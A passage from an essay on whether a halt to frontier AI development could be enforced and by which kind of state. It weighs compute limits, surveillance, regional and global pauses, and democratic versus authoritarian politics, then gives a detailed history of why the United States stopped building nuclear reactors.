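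Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes of this kind produced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023, and conclude that a regulatory limit on computation could substantially slow the improvement of methods. However, they had to extrapolate from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs in question. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and suspects that better data was the main reason.

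Other work supports the result of Gundlach's experiment, with similar reservations. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computation also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model excludes runaway self-improvement through software alone. A University of Chicago team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. Smaller advances continue without it, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, came close to the frontier although its developer faced limits on hardware.

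Limiting chips would probably slow frontier development a good deal, but not stop it. Peter Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of a halt, thinks they would also have to restrict research for a halt to last more than a few months.

### A global police state

Matthew Barnett worries most about restrictions on research. He argues that to stop people improving AI methods, governments would need to monitor the whole world and suppress what now counts as free speech. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so he sees no reason why human-level AI could not eventually run on a consumer device. He illustrates the policing this might take with Bostrom's imaginary "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that every citizen must wear. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a halt for more than a few decades.

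Peter Barnett suggests a much milder approach, in which governments could keep track of the few people who can meaningfully advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. A state that recruited many of them for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. But this depends on human researchers remaining essential. AI companies are racing to automate their work, and once AI could do the research, interviewing people would achieve little.

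Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary rules. He argues that an institution survives for centuries only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping. The Soviet Union had plenty of force, but in his admittedly simplified account it fell because even its elite stopped believing in it. This is a good reason to doubt that a police state would last, but it does not show that ordinary rules would survive once anyone with a home computer could break them.

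One reader of Barnett's essay thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because people and states would almost certainly rather resume AI development than accept it. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This shows that people can end up under such governments, but not that one government could rule everyone. The reader's objection supports Barnett's forecast, because states that would rather have advanced AI than a police state would end the halt if nothing milder could maintain it.

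Barnett also cites Bertrand Russell, who decided between 1945 and 1948 that only a world government could prevent nuclear annihilation, and that the West should threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike to get one. Barnett uses the example to warn against drastic remedies. But Russell's mistake was to think that nothing short of a world government would work, and Barnett says something close to this about AI. States have avoided nuclear war for eighty years without a world government, although avoiding a war requires less of them than giving up a valuable technology.

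### Regional halts and a global one

The economist Robin Hanson opposes a pause in *This time is always different* (2026), arguing that opponents of big changes have often managed to block them in some region for a time, and that on average this went badly for the region. Every big change is unprecedented in some way, so he wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than the others. He thinks people would learn little about AI during a pause, since most of what they know comes from using it. He also calls the powers a committee would need to enforce a worldwide pause "scary huge".

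A reader objected that a region that blocks a change can fall behind others that adopt it, but that in a global pause nobody would be ahead. The regional cases are therefore little guide to what people would lose in a global pause. They are also little guide to how one would end. Hanson says that outside forces have sometimes pushed blocked changes through later, as the competition argument predicts, but a global halt would face no outside forces unless some state broke it first. Another reader thought the record might be misleading because opponents tend to win when they are right, so the harmful changes never happen and nobody counts them.

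Hanson adds that no committee has ever held back a change until it judged the change good and then allowed it; he says committees typically keep blocking it. The gene-splicing pause of 1974 is at least a partial exception. If he is right about most committees, halts can last a long time, which makes it harder to believe that competition always defeats them.

A commenter on his post cited nuclear power as the classic example of a change blocked indefinitely. Another replied that the United States still has 94 working reactors, China 63 and France 57. Other countries kept building reactors, but for decades this competition did not end the American stall. The United States could generate electricity in other ways, so it lost little by not building and faced little pressure to resume. If the gains from advanced AI turned out to be similarly modest, an AI halt could also last.

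### Where the two sides have to disagree

Anyone who expects competition to defeat a halt must believe that the gains from advanced AI will be very large and that governments will recognise them in time to act. If one country doubled its output in three years, its rivals would be convinced of the gains. But if every country halted, there would be no such example, and officials would have to rely on forecasts and on what existing models could do.

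The other disagreement is over how long a few actors will control the means of producing advanced AI. Most AI chips are now in large data centres, many of them American, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast. Peter Barnett says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments may find out only after they have passed that point. Two governments could maintain a halt for about thirty years if a few factories and a few thousand researchers remain essential for that long, but not if a laboratory with a few hundred ordinary chips can train advanced AI by 2035.

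## The arguments over which kind of state would halt first

The governments of the United States and China are the two best placed to enforce a halt. An American president faces voters, courts and fifty state governments, while China's leaders face only checks that they control. Some people conclude from this difference that democracies would halt advanced AI first, and others that authoritarian states would. Arguably neither would, since both kinds of leader have strong reasons to continue.

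### Voters, courts and protest

Elections give politicians a reason to act on public fear. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, when a politician's own view on an issue comes to differ from the position most likely to win re-election, either voters replace the politician or the politician sees the risk and changes position first.

The Dutch government acted first in 1986. Its plans for two new nuclear power stations were already controversial when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, shortly before a national election. The government quickly postponed its decision and ordered new studies of whether the stations were safe or necessary, according to *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995). Koopmans and Duyvendak think that a few years earlier, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet authorities would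 have kept quiet about such an accident and not evacuated the area. If nobody had heard about the accident, it would not have put pressure on any government to halt nuclear power.

Between elections, opponents can turn to veto points, which are institutions, such as courts or local governments, that can block a project. The standard account of how these affected nuclear power is political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). It compares four democracies with similar anti-nuclear movements and similar pro-nuclear alliances of industry and officials. It classifies each by how open its political system was to new demands and how strong the state was, meaning how capable it was of carrying out its decisions. Sweden was open and strong, the United States open and weak, France closed and strong, and West Germany closed and weak. Opponents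 mostly lobbied, petitioned and took part in official proceedings in the open systems, and were more likely to confront the authorities in the closed ones.

Reactor delays fit this scheme fairly well. By 1984, reactors due for completion in the late 1970s were an average of 86 months late in the United States and 56 in West Germany, the two weak states, but 26 in Sweden and 16 in France. The American delay had grown by about a year since the start of the decade, while the French one had hardly changed.

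The right to sue is not enough to stop an industry. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany ever permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Opponents also sued often in France, according to *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (2024), a study of anti-nuclear litigation in the same four countries, yet France had the shortest delays. Where lawsuits did matter, they probably did so by causing delays, which are expensive for a company that has borrowed billions to build a reactor.

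Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, explains why a movement in a weak state can often veto a project it dislikes but will struggle to get a new law passed. Federalism, separate branches of government, a fragmented civil service and referendums all give outsiders ways to intervene, but they also make it hard for anyone to pass and enforce a new policy. If AI follows the same pattern, American opponents are more likely to stop a data centre than to ban the training of frontier models, and a halt would more likely be a de facto ban than an outright one.

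### Why democracies differ from one another

France held competitive elections throughout this period, but its voters did not halt nuclear power, and it built reactors almost on schedule. This counts against the argument that democracies would halt AI because voters can object.

France's greater need for nuclear power explains only part of why its nuclear debate went so differently from West Germany's. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* points out that countries with their own gas or oil planned small nuclear programmes and listened to critics, while countries without them were reluctant to cut back. But West Germany also depended heavily on imports, which supplied 58% of its energy, compared with 75% in France.

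Chernobyl was close to a natural experiment because neighbouring countries reacted differently to the same accident. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, children could not play on the grass and nobody ate the lettuce, while French officials across the bridge in Strasbourg declared similar lettuce harmless. Protest surged in West Germany, rose somewhat in Switzerland and barely changed in France or the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute this largely to politics. West Germany already had a vigorous campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, which had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the accident, and the main opposition party supported it. In France all the major parties continued to back nuclear power. The accident strengthened a movement that already had powerful allies but did not create one where such allies were missing.

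Kolb thinks that Kitschelt and others overstated the role of institutions. In a comparison of 18 rich democracies before Chernobyl, Kolb found that public opinion, splits among political leaders and how achievable the movement's goal was also shaped the result. This makes sense, partly because scholars classify the same country's institutions differently. Kitschelt classed Sweden as open and West Germany as closed, but Kriesi, who looked only at formal institutions, placed Sweden among the centralised states that offer outsiders few ways in and called Germany quite open.

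The argument that democracies would halt AI first applies only to those with many veto points and a political class that disagrees about AI. The United States has the veto points, but rivalry with China could remove the disagreement, since politicians who disagree on most other issues may still unite against a foreign competitor.

### Rulers who need no permission

An authoritarian government can close an industry by order. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* (2023) says that China's government is "free from the burden of compromise" and can therefore regulate AI more swiftly and secretly than the United States. Such a government also needs less evidence than an American regulator, which usually has to be ready to defend its reasons in court. China's rules on recommendation algorithms forbid companies to "disrupt economic and social order", a phrase so vague that officials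 can apply it to almost anything.

On this view, authoritarian rulers would halt advanced AI because they fear any power they do not control. Asia Society attributes the wording of China's AI rules partly to Xi Jinping's "obsession with making sure no alternate center of power develops". According to The Diplomat, Chinese regulators blocked the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group when the company grew too powerful, and a recent meeting of the Communist Party's leadership listed rogue AI among the most serious threats to the country.

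On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called DMMF questioned the common claim that China would build human-level AI if Western companies stopped. One reason for doubt was "the tremendous challenges powerful AI systems may pose to the governing party" and its ideology. Someone replied that China would not want language models to "destabilise its censorship agenda". Neither claimed that the Party would never allow an AI it could not control. DMMF called the outcome "highly uncertain" and also cited China's trouble getting chips, which might prevent it from building such AI even if it wanted to.

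In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) argue that this kind of fear should lead a ruler to block a technology when the political danger outweighs the benefit. A new technology usually helps a ruler by making people richer, so they are more content and pay more tax. But it can also enrich rivals or cause unrest in unexpected places, a danger the economists call the political replacement effect.

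One version of their argument concerns where a ruler sends troops. Suppose a country has *K* regions, of which *N* are dangerous, and the ruler has *M* troops. *Q*(*m*) is the chance that a revolt succeeds in a dangerous region with *m* troops. While nothing changes, the ruler knows which regions are dangerous and divides the troops among those alone, so the chance of losing power is

1 − [1 − *Q*(*M*/*N*)]<sup>*N*</sup>

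A new technology changes who wins and who loses, so the ruler no longer knows where the danger lies and has to spread the troops over the whole country. The chance of losing power becomes

1 − [1 − *Q*(*M*/*K*)]<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has twelve regions, three of them dangerous, and that its ruler has twelve battalions. A revolt has a 5% chance of succeeding against four battalions and a 20% chance against one. If the technology leads the ruler to station one battalion in every region instead of four in each dangerous one, the ruler's chance of losing power rises from about 14% to about 49%, even though the public is no angrier than before. A ruler in that position might well give up a lot of economic growth to avoid the change.

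The emperors of Russia and Austria-Hungary seem to have reasoned this way about railways and factories. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, wrote that Austria-Hungary came to regard railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". By 1860 Britain had eight times as much industry per person as Russia. As Russia's rulers had feared, industrialisation brought unrest to the cities and then the revolution of 1905.

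The theory predicts that rulers are likely to block technology when they face little organised competition but still fear losing power, so it does not apply to authoritarian rulers in general. Secure rulers have no need to block technology. Britain's landed aristocracy, for example, accepted industry even though it reduced the value of their land. Leaders who face intense competition do not block it either, because a rival who promised growth would replace them.

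For AI, this leaves open whether a particular regime feels threatened and whether AI would weaken it at all. A reader of the essay *China won't win the AI race* suggested that the Party may realise it can use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity, perhaps better than people can. In the troop example, that would be like giving the ruler more battalions. The Party would then have reason to fear only AI it could not control, and a ruler can easily be wrong about which AI that is.

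### Reasons for both to carry on

Democratic leaders may fear losing a race more than they fear AI. DMMF wrote that in nearly every discussion of a pause, several people answered that if the West did not build human-level AI, China would. Asia Society found that even members of Congress who wanted ethical rules for AI tended to present them as a way to compete. An argument like this can unite parties that disagree on other issues, and division between parties is one of the conditions that Kolb found helpful to protest.

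Authoritarian leaders are under similar pressure. They cannot justify their rule by winning elections, so many rely on growth and national strength, and advanced AI could bring both. A participant in the DMMF discussion who had spent almost a decade in China thought its government was under the same pressures as any other. This person dismissed Chinese talk of restraint as "sour grapes", because a country with no advanced AI gives up nothing by promising to be careful with it. That suspicion was reasonable at the time, but by late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had briefly beaten OpenAI on a test of advanced mathematics. Even then, The Diplomat described Beijing's approach to AI development as more hands-off than one would expect, and predicted that Beijing would intervene more as AI's power became clearer, partly to help its own companies.

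Foreign threats also weaken a ruler's motive to block new technology. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who falls behind may lose the country to an invader, so refusing a technology becomes dangerous too. Russia's rulers stopped opposing industry after losing the Crimean War, which supports the view that competition ends halts, although in this case it took a military defeat.

Acemoglu and Robinson predict that competitive elections favour new technology, but their basic model includes no accidents and assumes that people want the extra output. If voters fear a technology, electoral competition pushes politicians against it, as it did in the Netherlands in 1986.

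The rivals might also stop together under an agreement like the one Peter Barnett proposes, so that neither kind of state would have to halt first. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which argues that China should want such a treaty too if it reliably bound everyone else.

### Ability, wish and how long a halt lasts

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the ability to halt AI with the desire to halt it. An authoritarian state is more able to halt AI, but Kriesi observes that, in general, the capacity that lets a strong state act on a demand also lets it resist one. France could have stopped building reactors more easily than the United States could, but its leaders did not want to.

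In a country with many veto points, a halt can happen even if no national leader wants one. Local refusals, lawsuits and new safety requirements each have their own supporters, and together they may stop an industry. A halt in an authoritarian state depends almost entirely on a few leaders, which makes it harder to forecast from outside because their fears are mostly private and can change suddenly.

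An order from the top does not guarantee compliance either. In a 1983 book, part of which later appeared in Slovenian as *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, Kitschelt warned that a very centralised state can be bad at carrying out complicated policies, because a small elite may be overwhelmed by information and struggle to control its subordinates. It is fairly easy to check that a power station has closed, but making sure that no laboratory or military unit trains a forbidden model would be much harder, particularly if lower-level officials thought the order was a mistake.

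A government that can easily order a halt can also easily withdraw the order. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its account of the research that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson a Nobel prize, describes a commitment problem in which people often cannot believe an autocrat's promise of economic reform because the autocrat will later have a reason to break it. An autocrat's promise to stop developing AI has the same weakness. Foreign governments would have little reason to rely on it without inspections, and a company that expected the ban to end soon might keep its team together.

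Democracies can also reverse themselves after an election, but the veto points that help start a halt can also help preserve it. Success can strengthen the opposition too. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that protests against American nuclear plants increased after a company cancelled a reactor, because the victory emboldened activists and they stayed mobilised. A government that wanted to restart the industry would have faced more organised opponents than the one that let it stall.

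The table sets out what each argument predicts in five situations.

| Situation | If democracies halt first | If authoritarian states halt first | If neither halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an accident | Voters force a halt; authoritarian rulers hide the accident | Rulers order a halt within days, while democracies debate | Both fix the fault and continue |
| Slow public unease | Lawsuits and local refusals build up into a de facto ban | Rulers halt only if they expect unrest | Leaders regulate consumer AI and protect frontier development |
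| Rivalry | Local opposition continues despite it | Rulers halt only if they fear AI more than the rival | Both speed up |
| Rulers feel threatened | Politicians fear for their seats and follow public opinion | Rulers stop AI they cannot control | Rulers take over AI companies and keep building |
| Reversing a halt | Slow, because opponents can block a restart | Quick, because one order is enough | Any brief halt ends once a rival gains |

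An accident would be a poor test of these arguments, because it could lead either kind of state to halt and the main difference would be speed. A slow rise in public unease would be a much better test. If people grew steadily more worried about AI for ten years without a disaster, and data centres became nearly impossible to build in the United States while China kept building them, the difference would be hard to explain except by veto points.

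## Why the United States stopped building reactors

The United States stopped building reactors gradually, which its veto points made possible. No president tried to end reactor building, and the regulator never refused a construction permit. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found from the licensing records that whenever an application failed, the utility had withdrawn it. Utilities gave up because reactors had become too slow and expensive to build. The case is a good precedent for a halt to AI if frightened voters and their regulators caused those delays and costs, but a much weaker one if reactors were simply a bad investment.

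### The order boom and its end

In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete nuclear plants at a fixed price and paid for any overrun themselves. In *Where did the turnkey contracts go?*, Devanney counts 14 of these "turnkey" plants, all begun between 1965 and 1968. General Electric charged $60 million for one of them, Oyster Creek, and critics of the industry claimed that building it cost the company as much as $90 million. The fixed prices made reactors look cheap, and utilities soon began to order them on ordinary contracts, under which the utility paid for overruns.

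*Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the U.S. Energy Information Administration, reports that utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In 1994 it had 99 gigawatts. In 1973 the commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of electricity in 2000, almost three times the actual share.

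Costs were already rising early in the boom. In *Nuclear Plant Costs*, an article for the American Nuclear Society, Davis (2016) cites a March 1968 commission report that put the previous year's increase at 15–20%. Labour and materials accounted for about six percentage points of this. The rest came from interest, longer schedules and changing safety requirements, including an allowance for altering work already done.

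On 23 July 1971 an appeals court agreed with opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the commission was not complying with the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. The commission now had to prepare its own environmental statement for each plant, including many that it had already partly approved. By its own account, it had 97 reactors waiting for permits or licences at the start of 1972 (quoted in Davis 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*).

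Licensing stopped for about a year and a half. The ruling was only one reason, because by January 1972 the commission had already gone about a year without issuing a construction permit or full-power licence. Benson's figures also show review times lengthening from the late 1960s. Construction permits issued before the ruling took 14 months on average, while applications filed after it took 33.

In January 1972 the commission opened hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Critics accused the commission of intimidating staff engineers who had doubts, and the accusations damaged its reputation. Congress then split up the commission because it had been both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which only regulated, began work in 1975.

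By then orders were collapsing. Apart from the two new Vogtle reactors, no American reactor ordered after 1973 has entered service, and the last order before the long gap came in 1978. Orders collapsed even though President Nixon had asked the commission in November 1973, during the oil crisis, to speed up licensing so that a plant would take about six years instead of ten.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing until February 1980. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors well before the accident. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that 40% of US cancellations preceded it. Cancellations continued through the 1980s. A utility in Washington State cancelled several plants after their estimated cost rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion,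 and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

Shoreham, on Long Island, was a rare case in which local officials stopped a plant after the utility had finished building it. The NRC required evacuation exercises, and Suffolk County refused to take part. After years of delay the NRC granted a licence anyway, reasoning that the police would surely help in a real emergency. But New York State offered to buy the plant for one dollar and dismantle it (Cohen 1990, *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*), and Shoreham never entered commercial service.

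In September 2007 the NRC received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades. Over the following year it received 16 applications for 24 reactors, according to economist Lucas Davis's *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (2011). Only the two at Vogtle have opened. Construction also began on two in South Carolina, but the owners cancelled them after the cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion.

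### How the ratchet worked

Rules kept getting stricter partly because of ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". ALARA sets no fixed level at which engineers can stop reducing exposure. They have to ask whether a further reduction would be reasonable, and almost any reduction the owner can afford may seem so.

Devanney, who campaigns for nuclear power, argues that rules of this kind push up the cost of reactors until they are no cheaper than the alternative. The evidence comes from Bupp and Derian's history *Light Water*. In 1970 coal could just compete with nuclear power at 25 to 30 cents per million British thermal units. By 1976 coal cost about four times as much and could still just compete, so the cost of nuclear power must have risen at a similar pace.

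ALARA cannot be the whole explanation. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that every country has adopted it, as has the US Navy, which has often built nuclear vessels on time and on budget. Many of the expensive new requirements were meant to protect plants against earthquakes, fires, floods and burst pipes, and had little to do with routine radiation exposure.

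The rules on accidents had no obvious stopping point either. Regulators imagined a way for a plant to fail, required a defence against it, and then required further defences in case the first failed. They changed the rules whenever engineers learned of another way for a reactor to fail. The number of regulatory guides, which tell companies what designs and methods the regulator will accept, grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Cohen cites a study in which a plant of the same output needed 41% more steel, 27% more concrete, 50% more piping and 36% more electrical cable by the late 1970s than at the start of the decade.

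Relaxing a rule was politically hard. The NRC once proposed to stop regulating radioactive materials that exposed nobody to more than one millirem a year, about 1/600 of the average American's annual exposure. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. Five states banned these materials from their landfills, and the NRC suspended the policy.

New rules did the most damage when they applied to plants already under construction. Regulators could require design changes, called backfits, after they had approved a plant or while it was being built. American utilities often started building before the design was complete, which made late changes more likely. Cohen describes crews having to install new equipment inside finished walls, and sometimes chipping out concrete they had already poured. If two pipes got in each other's way, engineers at head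 office now had to check the effect on vibration and earthquake resistance before a supervisor could move one a few inches, while the pipefitters waited.

A 1980 study cited by IFP found that workers at nuclear sites lost much of each week: 11 hours because materials or tools were missing, 8 because they were waiting for other crews or had no room to work, and almost 6 redoing work. Design changes made each of these problems worse, though not all of the lost time was the regulator's fault.

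Meanwhile the utility was paying interest. Suppose it builds a $5 billion plant, pays $1 billion at the start of each of five years, and borrows at 10%. The first instalment accumulates five years of interest and the last accumulates one, so the total cost at completion, in billions of dollars, is

1.1⁵ + 1.1⁴ + 1.1³ + 1.1² + 1.1 ≈ 6.7

If a lawsuit or a new rule then keeps the finished plant closed for five years, the cost grows to

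6.7 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 10.8

Interest during the five-year delay has raised the plant's cost by 61%, although nobody has done any further work on it. Its overnight cost, meaning the cost if it were built at once without interest, is still $5 billion. The same delay before the first payment would have added no interest.

American plants increasingly suffered the more expensive kind of delay. Utilities usually applied for a plant's separate operating licence after they had begun to build. Benson finds that the review took an average of 21 months for licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. Construction continued during much of the review, so not all of the extra months were idle.

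Inflation made long construction times more expensive. The engineering firm United Engineers, which estimated plant costs for the Department of Energy, added 17% to the cost of a reactor begun in 1967 to cover interest and rising prices. It added 220% for a reactor begun in 1980, because it expected construction to take twelve years with inflation at 12% a year.

### How much costs rose, and when

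Overnight costs rose steeply too. Gielecki and Hewlett report these averages for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

| Construction began | First estimate | Actual cost | Actual cost as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
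| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

In ten years the real cost of a plant, excluding interest, more than tripled. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) calculates a larger increase, with reactors begun in the late 1970s costing nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and taking 2.4 times as long to build. Utilities raised their initial estimates over the years, but never by enough. Even when a plant was 90% complete, the estimate was about 14% too low on average. Requirements that kept changing during construction could explain this, but so could habitual optimism among utilities.

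Some accounts blame Three Mile Island for the increase in costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that costs "went through the roof" for the plants under construction at the time, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result. According to figures in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), reactors under construction during the accident that opened later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

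The accident hurt those projects, but the comparison exaggerates its effect, because reactors still unfinished in 1979 had usually started later than those already in service or had run into more trouble. Costs had also been rising for years. Among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, construction costs increased by 190%, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. The cost increases from the safety changes after Three Mile Island were substantial, but not enough to end an industry. IFP cites an estimate that the changes added 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to its material cost.

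### Whether costs had to rise

If reactors get more expensive wherever people build them, American regulation is less to blame for the rise in American costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested whether they do, using overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

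Koomey, Hultman and Grubler rejected both the method and the conclusion. They objected mainly to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. As the $5 billion example shows, a country's construction times could double without changing its overnight costs, so the measure omits much of what long delays cost investors.

They also questioned the data. South Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. The French total of €73 billion left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including those costs and interest would have raised it to €106 billion. Costs had fallen in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, but Koomey and colleagues thought those small early reactors were of little use for judging the costs of the large ones that followed.

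They are right that costs rose in nearly every country from the 1970s, and that a study of what reactors cost investors should include interest. But their corrections do not bring other countries' costs up to American levels. The missing €10 billion would raise the French overnight total by 14%. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts the most expensive American plants at nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, compared with about $5,700 for the most expensive Japanese plants begun since the 1980s. Including interest would probably widen the gap, since American plants also took longer to build.

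France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, taking on average 2.6 years less for each than the United States did. A single state-owned company, EDF, ordered them in long series of the same design. Its chief executive recalled that when an engineer had a clever idea during construction, the answer was "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing". Costs rose when EDF moved to a new, more complex design, but tended to fall as it built more reactors of the same design.

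South Korea settled on a standard design in 1984 and kept building it. By the utility's own figures, the overnight cost fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, then rose slightly. A 2012 scandal over parts certification delayed several later plants and is a reason for caution about how South Korea kept its costs so low.

These comparisons suggest that the large American increase was avoidable, but they do not show that regulation alone caused it. The French and South Korean programmes each had one powerful customer as well as steady rules. The United States had four competing reactor manufacturers and dozens of utilities, each wanting a plant to its own specification, so American builders would have had fewer chances to repeat a design even under stable rules.

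### Demand, interest rates and management

Reactors also became less necessary. American electricity demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. If a plant took ten years to build, demand at the new rate would be only a third higher when it opened, rather than 2.2 times as high. Many utilities had ordered far too much capacity of every kind, and reactors they had barely started were obvious ones to cancel.

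Slow growth in demand explains why orders collapsed in the mid-1970s better than it explains why they did not recover. Demand kept growing, and utilities later built other kinds of plants. Pielke reports in the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that electricity generation from natural gas has more than tripled since 2000, while nuclear generation has stayed the same. A gas plant can be running within two or three years and costs about a twentieth as much per kilowatt to build as Vogtle did, so reactors could not compete even though the country by then needed new power stations.

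High interest rates were another problem, especially for plants that took longest to build. In 1973 a reactor took about 7.5 years to build and a comparable coal or oil plant about 6, so rising rates already affected reactors more, and the gap widened as construction times grew. Benson lists high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates among the main reasons utilities abandoned reactors in the 1980s, along with lower demand forecasts and overspending.

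Many projects were also badly run. Will Davis cites a study from the early 1970s in which only about 12% of change notices at nuclear sites resulted from regulation. Others resulted from poor coordination between contractors, or from work that failed inspection because skilled tradespeople were scarce. But the study counted the notices rather than measuring their cost, and it predates most of the new rules. Utilities also had little reason to economise, since state regulators had long let them recover almost any construction cost from their customers.

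A comparison with coal plants separates the problems of reactors from those of the wider economy. Cohen reports that from 1976 to 1988 United Engineers' cost estimate for a typical reactor, excluding interest, rose by 13.6% a year, while its estimate for a coal plant rose by 7.7%. General inflation was 5.7%. In real terms, the coal plant became about 25% more expensive and the reactor about 2.4 times as expensive. Inflation and labour shortages affected both, so something specific to reactors must have caused most of the difference.

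Regulation could explain that, but the same estimates show that good management mattered a great deal. Costs for the best-run reactor projects rose by 8.4% a year, hardly faster than for coal. In 1987 these projects spent $660 per kilowatt on labour, compared with $1,520 for typical ones under the same regulator. Some may have been lucky, for instance because they were further along when a rule changed. Still, it was possible to build a reactor at a tolerable cost under the rules of the 1980s, though those rules made it easy for an average company to fail.

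Vogtle, by contrast, had a combined licence that covered a complete design, so its owners knew the rules in advance better than any earlier builder had. Westinghouse did have to redesign the shield around the reactor after the NRC ruled in 2009 that new plants must withstand an aircraft strike. But the Department of Energy, in a report that Pielke summarises, traced the overruns to late deliveries, unfinished engineering, inexperienced workers and components that failed 40–80% of their tests. After thirty years without new projects, few people in the country knew how to build a reactor, and this lack of experience helped prolong the stall.

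### What the extra scrutiny achieved

The rules were meant to make reactors safer, and there is some evidence that they did. Benson counted the safety reports that operators of 115 American reactors had to file between 1984 and 2020 on events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety systems. A 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports per month, after controlling for the reactor's age and size, the builders' experience and the politics of the state.

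The average review became 3.9 times as long after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Benson's estimate implies that an increase of that size goes with 42% fewer reports (3.9⁻⁰·⁴ is about 0.58). Benson acknowledges that this does not prove the longer reviews made the plants safer. The utilities that went through them may have differed in unrecorded ways, and most of the reported events were minor.

Other kinds of scrutiny showed no such benefit. Reactors that had waited longer for a construction permit were no safer by this measure, and neither were those where the state government had intervened heavily. But state intervention was associated with delay, and after 1971 it was more common in liberal states. Benson suspects that state officials cared mainly about a plant's location and objected to its design as a way to oppose the site.

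Reactors also improved greatly once they were running. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, a far bigger change than any Benson links to licensing. For operating licences, Benson's result is evidence against the view, which Cohen describes as common among builders, that the added rules achieved nothing because every extra pipe is another pipe that can break.

The safety gains have to be weighed against the harm from the power stations that ran instead of reactors. AI Impacts estimates that if reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, they would prevent about 20,000 premature deaths from air pollution a year. If they replaced gas, they would prevent about 2,000. The reactors themselves would cause about 20 deaths a year. On these figures, rules that kept utilities burning coal caused far more deaths than they could have prevented by averting minor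 incidents. Large accidents would add to the deaths from nuclear power, but they would have to kill thousands of people every year to reverse this conclusion.

### How much fear contributed

Estimates of how much of the cost increase came from regulation vary widely. Cohen claimed that tightening regulation quadrupled the cost of a plant, by doubling the basic cost and then doubling it again through longer construction. Attributing the second doubling to regulation is doubtful, because inflation tripled over the same years and accounts for much of it.

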